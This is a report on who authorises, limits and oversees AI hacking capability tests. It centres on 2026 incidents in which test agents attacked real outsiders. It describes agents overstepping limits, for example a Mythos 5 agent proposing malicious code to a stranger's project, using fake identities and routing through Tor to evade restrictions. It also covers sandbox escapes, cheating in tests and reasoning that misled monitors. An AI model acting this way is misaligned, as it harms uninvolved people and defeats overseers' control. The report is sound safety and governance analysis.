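# Who authorises AI capability tests, who sets their limits and who oversees them

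## What a capability test is and who takes part in it

A capability test measures the most an AI model can do in a dangerous field such as hacking, regardless of what it would do in ordinary use. The companies that build the leading models run these tests themselves and also bring in specialist firms, non-profits and government institutes. Much of this testing happens before a model is released, when nobody yet knows how capable it is. The results help the company decide what protection the model needs and give governments some warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

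In 2026, several tests affected people and organisations that had never agreed to take part. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July, the earliest from April. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* covers a test in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

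It helps to know how a capability test works and who is involved before asking who allowed those tests, who set their limits and who is accountable for them.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Developers train publicly released models to refuse harmful requests and add separate filters, known as classifiers, to block attempts at misuse. A model with reduced safeguards runs without those filters so that testers can measure what it is able to do. If a filtered model fails to break into a computer, the tester cannot tell whether it lacked the skill or the filter blocked it.

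The difference matters because filters fail. The Indian Express reported in a May 2026 profile of AISI that the institute's staff took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT and have it give hacking tips. That tested the safeguards while they were on, whereas a capability test removes them to find out what the model can do without them. A developer that knows this can judge how strong the filter has to be.

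Tests differ in how far they reduce a model's safeguards. The models in Anthropic's three incidents ran without classifiers and without the usual monitoring for misuse, but they kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training too. Testers then try to bring out the model's abilities as fully as they can. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before the institute changed its name in February 2025, lists several methods: better-worded instructions, extra training on the kind of task being tested, and software that gives the model tools such as internet access. Even with these methods, AISI thought it was far from being able to claim that it had found the most a determined attacker might get out of a model.

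The test itself is hazardous because the tester takes a model of unknown ability, removes the filters that would stop it from attacking anything, and instructs it to attack. Anthropic wrote that running tests this way is safe only if the environment properly contains the model, and that the filters on its public models would have blocked what happened in its incidents. Without the filters, safety depends on the containment, whoever is monitoring the test, and any restraint the model learned in training.

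### A hacking test from start to finish

The simplest hacking test is "capture the flag", a format borrowed from security contests. The designers hide secret information, the flag, on a computer, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or does not. But a single challenge tests one skill, and a real attack uses many in sequence, so AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many machines.

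One of these ranges is called The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploration to full takeover, and estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The goal is to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, which serves as the flag. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the researchers connect the model to standard security-testing software and to a simple program that lets it issue a command, read the result and choose the next one. A model that acts in this way is called an agent. It is given its goal and then works alone. The 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and the agent's score depends on how many it reaches.

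A run can be very long. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. When the record of earlier work grows too long for the model to process at once, the software condenses it.

The whole test takes place in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the model's actions away from other systems. The machines in The Last Ones are virtual, meaning they exist only as software on a larger computer. A sandbox may block access to some systems but not others. In the July test, AISI walled the agents off from its own infrastructure but deliberately left them connected to the internet, and they reached strangers without breaking out of the sandbox.

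A tester learns little from one run, since the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI gave Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that it tested in April 2026, ten attempts at The Last Ones. It was the first model to complete the range, succeeding on three attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. The next best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts at each of dozens of challenges, repeated for every new version of every model, add up to a very large number of runs. When Anthropic went back through its hacking tests in July, it reviewed 141,006 runs in which the model might have reached the internet.

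The simulation's limits give testers reason to make it more realistic. The Last Ones has no active defenders, and an agent faces no penalty for setting off an alarm, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network. The models are also becoming too capable for the tests. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer version of Mythos Preview soon finished The Last Ones in six attempts out of ten and also completed the institute's second range, which no model had done before. Success rates on AISI's shorter tasks had become so high that the institute could measure differences between models only by capping them at 2.5 million tokens. AISI therefore planned harder ranges with active defences. Harder and more realistic tests give better information, but they also require stronger containment.

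### Developer, tester, host and outsider

Four parties matter in any capability test. The developer built the model. The tester designs and runs the test. The host is the organisation whose computers the test runs on. An affected outsider is a person or organisation that the test reaches even though they did not agree to take part.

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Anthropic was both developer and tester when it began hacking tests in February 2025, running its own Claude Sonnet 3.7 on a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. AISI was tester and host in July 2026, when it ran other companies' models in its own research environment. Irregular, a security firm, hosted the tests behind Anthropic's three incidents. It also shared the tester's role, since it supplied the environment and chose at least one of the fictional targets, while Anthropic wrote the instructions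 to the model. Outsiders can also become involved. GitHub, the code-sharing platform that AISI's agents misused, helped the institute remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

How these roles are divided affects what can go wrong. If one organisation is the developer, tester and host, it is solely responsible for an open internet connection, but no other party is there to notice the mistake. If the roles are split, each party may assume that the other has checked. Anthropic attributed the open internet connection in its tests to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular.

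### AISI, METR and Irregular

Three outside testers recur in the events of 2026, and each gets at the models on a different footing.

AISI is a directorate of the British government's science and technology department. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023. According to the Indian Express profile, by May 2026 it had about 100 staff and £360 million of public money, which made it one of the largest bodies of its kind. It has no regulatory power, and developers do not tell it how they train their models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. It tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements.

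METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does accept free access to their models and large amounts of free computing. METR runs its own tests and reviews other people's. In 2026 it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. Anthropic and AISI, which is one of METR's funders, also each asked METR to review their July incidents. Under METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

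CTech's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* describes Irregular as an Israeli company, founded in 2023 and formerly called Pattern Labs, whose clients include OpenAI, Anthropic and government bodies. Google DeepMind has also hired it, as Holmes reports in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*. Irregular has access to models because their developers pay it to test them. In its funding announcement, Irregular (2025) reported annual revenue in the millions of dollars.

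Irregular, METR and AISI all depend on the developers, though in different ways. Irregular could lose a customer. METR and AISI have no fees at stake, but they could not test a developer's unreleased models if it stopped cooperating. This dependence matters whenever someone proposes one of these bodies as a check on the companies.

### What accountability means

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, distinguishes two senses of accountability in *Two Concepts of Accountability*. People often use "accountable" to praise an organisation that behaves openly and well. The narrower sense refers to a mechanism through which somebody can call an organisation to account. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defines this mechanism as one in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions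 and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

The forum can be a minister, a parliament, a court, an audit office or a professional body. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as damaging publicity. Somebody other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, usually exposes a failing and leaves it to parliament to act. Scholars disagree over whether the definition should include consequences. Some hold that reporting and debate are enough, but Bovens requires at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it an actor is only handing over information.

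Publishing an account does not by itself meet Bovens's definition of accountability, because it does not give a forum, meaning a particular person or body, the right to an answer. Anthropic and AISI were transparent in publishing detailed accounts of their incidents on their websites, and a forum would need such accounts. AISI does have a forum, because British civil servants answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. A private company has no such chain above it. Bovens was writing about bodies that exercise public authority, so applying his definition to a company takes some care, and the first step is to establish whether a forum exists.

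Accountability is different from responsibility for a task, blame and legal liability. Responsibility for a task is the duty to see that something gets done, such as checking that a test network has no way out to the internet. A person can have that duty without having to justify how they performed it. Blame is a judgement that somebody did wrong. Anyone can make that judgement, and accountability need not lead to it, because a forum may hear an account and approve. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone or order them to pay, and Bovens treats courts as only one of several kinds of forum. In its post, for example, Anthropic cited a "blameless postmortem culture" and wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It took on a task and set blame aside, but neither step gave outsiders any power to question the company.

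Bovens also separates accountability, which comes after the fact, from control, which includes orders and rules set beforehand. Permission for a test, limits on it and the power to halt it are forms of control, so an organisation could have all three working properly without being accountable to anyone.

### Three decisions that are easy to confuse

Running a test, releasing a model and giving an outside body access to a model are separate decisions. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. It did, however, give access to AISI, the only government body outside the United States to receive it. AISI largely decided what to test, and it published the results six days after the announcement.

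The developer weighs the test results and decides for itself whether to release the system. AISI said in an early paper that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

Access can also depend on someone other than the tester and the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* says the administration "told" OpenAI and Anthropic to do so. Access returned after 17 days. AISI had not wanted the interruption, and the developers seem not to have wanted it either. British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, but AISI had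 written in September that no organisation outside the United States had Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

As a trusted partner, AISI can switch off the developers' filters against hacking. Doing so in a particular test, on a particular network with the internet within reach, requires a separate decision, which AISI had the authority to make in July 2026.

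## What it means to authorise a test

Authorising a capability test means permitting it under one's own name, within stated limits, and accepting the risk that remains. The permission must come from a person or body with the authority to give it, and it applies to a particular test or batch of tests. Accepting the risk matters as much as giving the permission, because precautions can fail, and nobody has to ask how likely that is unless someone must accept the risk beforehand.

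### What a complete authorisation contains

A complete authorisation lists the model version and its safeguards, the task, the targets, the network access, the number of runs, the duration, the monitoring, the name of the person who accepts the remaining risk, and the events that end the permission.

The model comes first because the risk of a test depends on the model. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. A permission that covers only one version lapses when the next version arrives, so somebody has to judge the risk again. The entry on safeguards records which filters are off and whether the model still has its safety training.

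The task entry sets out what the agent has to achieve and which means it may use. In some of AISI's July runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. Approving a task as designed does not authorise a faulty version of it.

Targets and network reach are easy to confuse. The targets are the systems that the agent is allowed to attack, while the network reach is everything it can connect to. An agent may need to download a tool from a public website that it has no permission to attack.

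The number of runs matters because dangerous behaviour can be rare. AISI's agents went outside the test in 10 of 122 runs, so a tester who ran the challenge once would probably have noticed nothing. Approving 122 runs means accepting a much larger chance that something goes wrong than approving one. Nobody can approve each run individually when a developer carries out more than a hundred thousand, as Anthropic did, so the permission has to cover a batch and state its size. A closing date stops anyone from continuing under an old permission.

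The monitoring entry lists who watches the runs, what they can see, and whether they watch live or read the records later. The entry for the remaining risk needs to name the person who accepts it, because "the team" doesn't tell an outsider whom to question. The last entry lists the events that end the permission, such as a connection to an unlisted address or a monitoring failure. After such an event, the test needs new permission to continue.

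### Settings, contracts, habits and silence

An agent's technical settings show what it can do, but not whether anyone authorised it to. AISI opened its agents' internet connection on purpose, while Anthropic's was open by mistake, but an engineer looking only at the two networks could not have told which connection someone had approved.

A contract between a developer and a tester settles matters such as payment, confidentiality and who pays for damage. It can include an authorisation, but a single contract often covers many tests, and the parties cannot use it to consent on behalf of people who did not sign it.

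It is harder to spot when habit sets the conditions of a test. AISI described its July set-up, with filters off and internet access on, as common practice in testing frontier models. That makes the choice easier to understand, but nobody signs off a common practice or has to reconsider it by a set date. AISI now wants staff to actively justify internet access instead of granting it by default.

Failing to prohibit an action is even further from authorising it. AISI had not specifically instructed its agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). It said such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. An authorisation permits only what the signatory listed, whereas a test with only a list of prohibitions leaves the agent free to do anything the designers failed to imagine.

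### What "unauthorised" means in law

British and American law both distinguish testing a computer's security from hacking it by whether the person has permission. The basic British offence, in section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, developed from an analogy with trespass. According to Wilson's *Computer (Mis)use and the Law* (2019), supporters of the offence argued that digital trespass was a new kind of criminal wrong because it compromised the integrity of a computer, program or system.

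Under section 17, a person's access to a program or data is unauthorised if they are not entitled to control access of that kind and have no consent from anyone who is. Similarly, an act done in relation to a computer is unauthorised unless the person doing it, "or causing it to be done", has responsibility for the computer and is entitled to decide whether the act may happen, or has consent from someone in that position.

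Consent therefore has to come from whoever controls the target, so even the head of a testing team cannot give it for a stranger's computer. Consent also applies only to a particular kind of access, so an organisation that lets the public read its web pages has not agreed to let the public into its database. The phrase about causing an act seems to cover a person who starts an agent that then acts alone, although whether that person commits an offence also depends on what they intended and knew. After AISI's July test, The Record asked the British government whether anyone had contacted the police about possible offences under the Act, but got no immediate answer (*Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers*).

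The American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, section 1030 of *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybercrime and the Law* says it prohibits seven categories of conduct involving unauthorised access. Congress defined "exceeds authorized access" as using permitted access to a computer to obtain or alter information that the person is not entitled to obtain or alter, but it did not define "without authorization". *Cybercrime's Scope*, an article on American computer crime statutes, contrasts this with ordinary trespass law, where the idea of authorisation seems clear. An agent that breaks into a stranger's server is easy to classify, but one that opens an ordinary account on a public platform and then misuses it is harder.

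### Why a tester cannot authorise everything its agent might do

The rule that consent must come from the target's side creates a difficulty for anyone who approves a test of a capable agent:

1. Only those entitled to control a system can permit an attack on it.
2. A capable agent may reach systems outside the test.
3. So permission for the test covers everything the agent might do only if enforced limits keep it away from those systems.

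The claim about entitlement has an exception, because the law can permit an intrusion that the owner would refuse. The American statute does not prohibit lawfully authorised investigative, protective or intelligence activity by the country's law enforcement and intelligence agencies. A company measuring its model's skill cannot rely on this exception. Many systems are also open to everyone for some purposes. Anybody may open a GitHub account and propose a change to a public project, so AISI's agents began with actions that GitHub allows. But GitHub confirmed that some of their actions broke its terms of service, so its general permission did not cover everything they did. Neither GitHub nor AISI could have consented on behalf of the project's maintainer, whom an agent tried to deceive using fake identities. So permission must come from whoever controls the system or from the law, and not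 merely from the tester's own management.

Whether an agent can reach outside systems depends on both the model and the network. A weak model with no connection may pose almost no risk. Even in AISI's test, 112 of the 122 runs stayed within bounds. Cutting the connection removes most of the danger, but not all of it. The Record reports that OpenAI's models escaped a sandboxed environment before they breached real infrastructure. Someone therefore has to judge the risk separately for each combination of model and network.

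Enforcing limits on a test restricts the agent to actions the tester has the right to allow. It doesn't give the tester any rights over strangers' computers. Instructing the agent to stay inside the test is worthwhile, but if nothing else restrains the agent, it may still do things that nobody had the right to allow.

One objection is that every experiment carries some risk to strangers. Chemists store flammable liquids in buildings with neighbours, and carmakers test prototypes on public roads, without asking everyone nearby. If testers needed consent for every conceivable consequence, they could not test anything.

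The person who authorises a capability test judges that the precautions are good enough and agrees to answer for that judgement. They accept the remaining risk, but they do not give the agent permission to break into anything. The risk need not be zero, but it differs from the risk of a remote accident at a chemist's store, because the tester has told the agent to attack. If the agent then breaks into a stranger's computer, the harm comes from the same skill that the test was meant to measure.

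The objection does show that the argument cannot settle how small the risk must be, or who may decide that for people who have no say. Those people gain something from the test, since defenders learn what attackers may soon be able to do, but they did not agree to take on the risk in return. A reasonable reading is that enforced limits can be imperfect, but must be strong enough against this particular model for a named person to accept the remaining risk.

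### How penetration testers get permission

Penetration testers, who are paid to hack an organisation's systems with its agreement, face the same problem of permission. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual solution. Before the test begins, the testers and the organisation agree on written rules of engagement. These rules authorise the testers to take specified actions without asking each time, including attacks that the organisation's policies normally forbid.

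The NIST template includes much of the same information as the nine entries. It lists every tester by name, the hours and place of work, the tools, and the addresses of the systems they may attack. An "exclude list" names systems they must leave alone, which might include a payroll database too important to risk. The rules also set out permitted and forbidden actions, the criteria for halting, and the process for restarting. At a minimum, the leader of the test team and a senior manager of the tested organisation sign them. Anyone who wants to depart from the rules needs specific permission, normally in writing, from the original signatory or whoever is in command.

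The list of names specifies who will attack, much as the model version does in an AI test. The number of runs in an AI test has no real counterpart in a human team's test, because a human team does not repeat the same attack from scratch a hundred times.

Scarfone and colleagues also cover computers that the client does not own. If part of the client's network sits on another company's equipment, that company usually has to consent in writing too, because the client cannot consent for it. A similar rule applies to machines that several organisations share.

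None of this makes a test safe, and Scarfone and colleagues accept that accidents can always happen. They recommend recording every command and having a plan for incidents. They also advise testers to stop after an incident, at least on the affected systems, until they receive approval to resume.

### How banks, testers and supervisors divide the work

In the financial sector, tests involve a supervising authority as well as the client and the hired testers. The European Central Bank (ECB) publishes TIBER-EU, a framework for simulated attacks on the live systems of banks and other financial firms. Banks that the ECB classes as significant must undergo these tests at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). Britain has had its own scheme, CBEST, since 2014.

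In both schemes, a hired firm studies who might attack the bank and how, and penetration testers then carry out the attack. A small group inside the bank manages the test and keeps it secret from the bank's defenders, so that they react as they would to a real intruder. The table draws on the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) and the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*.

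| Question | TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the test? | The tested firm | An executive sponsor in the tested firm |
| Who settles the scope? | The firm's management body approves it and the authority validates it | The regulator identifies the important services, the firm proposes the systems behind them, and the sponsor signs |
| Who can halt the test? | The firm's control team, at any time | The firm's control group, at any time |
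| What can the authority do? | Approve the plan of attack, or refuse to recognise the test | Request a test, oversee it, and review the scope |

Under TIBER-EU, the authority's test manager approves the plan of attack and every later change to it, but the tested firm, not the test manager, is accountable for how the test runs. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the firm's board hands the management of the test to a named control team lead, who needs a mandate to take full control of it. The firm remains accountable even when outside suppliers run some of the systems.

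TIBER-EU also separates the contract from the permission. The contract bars the testers from adding systems outside the scope, and from threatening or bribing employees. The testers must still get approval for a plan that lists the techniques they may and may not use. In CBEST, a test cannot move past the hiring stage until the firm has confirmed to the regulator that proper contracts exist. The Bank of England says the testers must also make sure they have permission for the systems in scope, or they could breach the Computer Misuse Act.

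CBEST testers must tell the regulator if they suspect the firm has narrowed the scope to hide a weak system, and the firm must report testers who manipulate the results. A CBEST exercise takes nine to 12 months on average, which would be far too slow for a developer testing every new version of a model. The developer could still divide the roles in the same way, but approve a standard type of test once, with strict conditions for using it again.

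### Where the comparison breaks down

Consent to attack the targets is easier to get for an AI capability test than for a security test of a bank, because the targets are usually simulated machines that belong to the host. But the bank's authorisation is a stronger safeguard. Its own systems are the most likely to fail if the test goes wrong, so the people who accept the risk have every reason to keep it low. In a capability test, the harm that matters most may fall on people who did not authorise the test.

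The larger difference is that human testers know the rules and answer for breaking them. Scarfone and colleagues call it critical that every tester reads and understands the rules, and they advise clients to make outside firms accept some of the risk, including possible liability for damage. Before a TIBER-EU test, the testers must disclose each team member's experience and role, and the ECB (2025) expects them to appoint a manager and a deputy. CBEST testers must follow enforceable codes of conduct. Professionals who are accountable in this way will often stay out of a forbidden system even when no technical barrier blocks them.

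An agent cannot lose a licence or pay damages. Testers can put the rules in its instructions, but they cannot be sure how it will apply them. AISI could not establish when its agents understood that they were acting on real people, or how far they believed they were in a fictional scenario. Human testers who are unsure whether something is in scope can ask their contact at the client, but an agent working alone has to decide for itself. The Record reports that in AISI's July test, one agent wrote "rules of engagement" for other agents on sharing limited access to an online service and passing on solutions.

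Written rules are still useful in an AI test, mainly to the people running it, who need to know what to build and when to stop. But the network and the monitoring have to provide the restraint that a human tester would exercise themselves, and the people who start the run have to answer for what the agent does.

### A specimen authorisation

In this invented example, a developer called Fenwright wants to know whether its unreleased model, Heron 3, can take over a simulated company network. Fenwright's staff will run the test on computers belonging to Calder, a hosting firm.

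| Entry | Authorisation |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Heron 3, version of 4 January 2027. Misuse filters off; safety training intact. |
| Task | Retrieve one hidden file from the simulated network, using only the tools supplied. The agent may not contact any person. |
| Targets | The 20 virtual machines in the simulated network. All other systems, including Calder's own, are on the exclude list. |
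| Network reach | The 20 machines and a local library of tools. No internet access. Each morning a Calder engineer checks from inside the network that it has no route out. |
| Number of runs | 40, with no more than eight at once and a limit of six hours each. |
| Duration | 11 to 15 January 2027, from 09:00 to 18:00 each day. |
| Monitoring | Two Fenwright staff watch every run live. Either of them can stop all runs. |
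| Remaining risk | A flaw in the virtual-machine software could let the agent into Calder's office network and, from there, onto the internet. Ruth Hallam, Fenwright's director of testing, accepts this risk. Iwan Prosser, Calder's head of security, consents for Calder's systems only. |
| End of permission | After the 40th run or at 18:00 on 15 January, whichever comes first. Immediately if the agent reaches an unlisted address, if the monitoring fails, if anyone changes the model, task or network, or if the task proves impossible by the intended route. Restarting requires both signatures again. |

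## Setting the limits of a test

The limits that Ruth Hallam signs for Heron 3 depend on what she believes about the model. If Heron 4 is much better at hacking, the same network may not contain it, and her reasons for accepting the risk will no longer apply. But the computers' settings will stay the same until somebody changes them.

A limit needs an owner who can explain it, and a date or event that forces the owner to decide again. Otherwise a limit chosen for a weak model carries over to a strong one by default, as happened at AISI in the summer of 2026.

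### The AISI test of July 2026

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one, 122 times in total, to compare the two ranges. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model open only to approved organisations, made 43 of those attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made 35. AISI chose to run the tests with the misuse filters off and the internet open because it wanted the agents to have the access that a human attacker would have, and to be able to download tools.

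Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions outside the test. Most were part of one effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. It mistook a stranger's public software project for part of the exercise, proposed malicious code to it, and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept the code. The effort lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). One agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

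On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the malicious proposal. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and switched off internal access to the most capable models. Within an hour of the alert it had ended every run and isolated the machines.

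That hour covers only AISI's response after it found out. The out-of-scope actions had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. General security monitoring raised the alert because the agent had used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. If the agent had not used Tor, AISI might have noticed even later. In the meantime, a stranger had spotted the malicious code and publicly warned about it, but the agent carried on.

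The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But AISI conceded that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that people's vigilance had prevented it where no technical barrier would reliably have done so.

### A judgement that outlived its models

AISI's first explanation is that the agents kept looking for a way to solve the range, and some of the ways they found involved real people. Very hard tasks seem to encourage this persistence, and the faulty prompts made the task look impossible by the intended route. But agents also went outside the test in some runs where they had all the instructions they needed, so better prompts alone would not have prevented the incident.

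The other causes AISI listed were its own choices about limits. It had left the internet connection open without purpose-built monitoring, and it had not told the agents to avoid interacting with the live internet or manipulating people. In its August post, AISI admitted that it had been slow to revisit its earlier acceptance of internet access, but it did not say who had made that decision or by when anyone had to reconsider it. It is therefore unclear whether someone failed to carry out a required review or no one was responsible for one.

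The first out-of-scope actions in AISI's own test came on 25 July, when there were already reasons to review the test's limits. In April, AISI (2026) had reported that an agent in one of its sandboxes worked out which organisation it was in and who was operating it, despite countermeasures. On 21 July, the institute reported cheating in all of its hacking tests, and OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

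These warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Cheating inside a test is less serious than attacking someone outside it, and AISI says it was surprised by how severe its agents' actions were. Still, AISI had seen models depart from the intended approach, and on an open network no technical barrier kept them from doing so in ways that affected the public. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. He found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" given the open network and the disabled filters.

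### What the follow-up study found

In October, AISI published a study of why the model had acted as it did, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt the test as a simulation with no real person as the target. They gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked it whether continuing would do harm. They also repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits did not make the model attack less often, according to *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (The Indian Express, 2026).

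When the researchers asked directly, the model often answered that the attack would harm real people. When they let it continue, it often concluded for unsound reasons that the people were simulated, and attacked. AISI calls this motivated reasoning, because the model's reasoning favours whatever conclusion lets it continue its task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models.

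In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the July transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The 83% applies only to replays from that point, so it isn't the chance that Mythos 5 would begin the attack in a fresh run.

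Both sets of results come from hacking tests, and the models may behave differently elsewhere. AISI also cautions that a model's written reasoning is not enough to establish what caused its actions.

The study gives anyone setting limits a reason not to rely on telling a model which people are real, since Mythos 5 had that information and attacked anyway. A ban on contacting anyone might work better because it is an order rather than a statement of fact, but models break orders too. In another Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite an instruction to stop before that step, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*.

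The false reasoning also complicates monitoring. Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the July behaviour immediately, but acknowledged that one of its AI monitors would probably have missed it because the model's reasoning made the actions look justified. A monitor that checks where an agent connects should be harder to mislead in this way than one that reads the agent's explanations. AISI (2026) wrote when introducing the study that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

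### Realism and containment

Testers have a good reason to give a model internet access. Attackers look up newly published flaws, download tools and study the people who work for their target. A model in a sealed network can do none of this, so it may score low only because it lacks access. If the developer then releases the model with weak filters, that mistake puts the public at risk.

Simulations also leave a lot out. On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that imitates the network of a fictional research company. The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), but it had no real users or human defenders. It also ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, which AISI calls unusual because most organisations now rely on outside cloud services, as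 Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. The lack of defenders makes the attack easier, but the lack of employees may make it harder because the agent has nobody to trick.

Open access puts strangers at risk and can also spoil the measurement. The Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours on a project unrelated to the range, a simulated network meant to test whether the model could take it over. AISI learned something important about the model's conduct from those hours, but little about whether it could take over the network.

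Testers can also choose something between full internet access and none. A local library can supply many of the tools agents need. Testers can allow a short list of websites, simulate websites and people, or have software inspect each request before it leaves. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it is hard to argue that a realistic test required the July setting.

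A model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in it. The follow-up study is mildly reassuring, because the behaviour that alarmed AISI in July appeared again in the simulation. In September, AISI also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in simulations and found that it attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. Testers can evidently study at least some of this behaviour without exposing anyone to it.

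Fully disconnecting test systems from the internet is difficult. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI cut many of the links between its test and training systems and the internet but kept some for logging, metrics and authentication. It then set AI agents to look for weaknesses, and they found that almost every remaining service had flaws giving limited internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. In September, OpenAI discovered that an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

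Even careful preparation can leave mistakes. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, which let them reach protected machines inside the simulation. The error did not affect anyone outside the simulation, but another error could if the tester relied on a single barrier.

Anthropic responded to the AISI incident by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On the evidence so far, realism justifies giving an agent the particular access that a test needs, but not an open connection by default. A tester who wants an open connection should have to explain what they couldn't measure with a narrower one, and why that information is worth the risk to people outside the test.

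### What AISI had changed by October

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident and committed to three changes before resuming them: controlling internet access more tightly, monitoring tests while they run, and reassessing how it designs tests and their environments. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes.

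Under the changes described in the August post, fine-grained controls were meant to restrict the cyber ranges' connections while keeping as much realism as possible. Live monitoring would flag or block out-of-scope actions as they happened. Designers would assume that a capable model might try to go beyond its task, and would limit in advance how far it could get. They would also check that each task was correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

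Anthropic had made a comparable change to its monitoring a month earlier. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes a classifier that looks for unexpected internet access or attempts to escape a test. When it finds either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Several AISI teams, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, also set out to improve how the institute decides about risk during tests. The clearest result is the new rule that staff must justify internet access. In July, the rule would have required staff to explain why agents that needed to download some tools should be able to reach the whole of GitHub. It will work only if somebody else is free to reject the explanation, and if an explanation accepted for one model does not automatically apply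 to the next.

By 1 October AISI could resume most of its testing, and it described the work so far as a first phase. It was also checking whether it had missed similar behaviour in past tests and, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, had scanned about 40,000 transcripts. The problem extends beyond AISI. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI warned that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, and offered to help developers agree on better ones.

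### How a rare event becomes a likely one

The number of runs is also a limit, and it is easy to set too high when each run looks safe. In AISI's test, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) included an out-of-scope action, compared with 1 in 35 (about 3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such action in a combined 44 runs.

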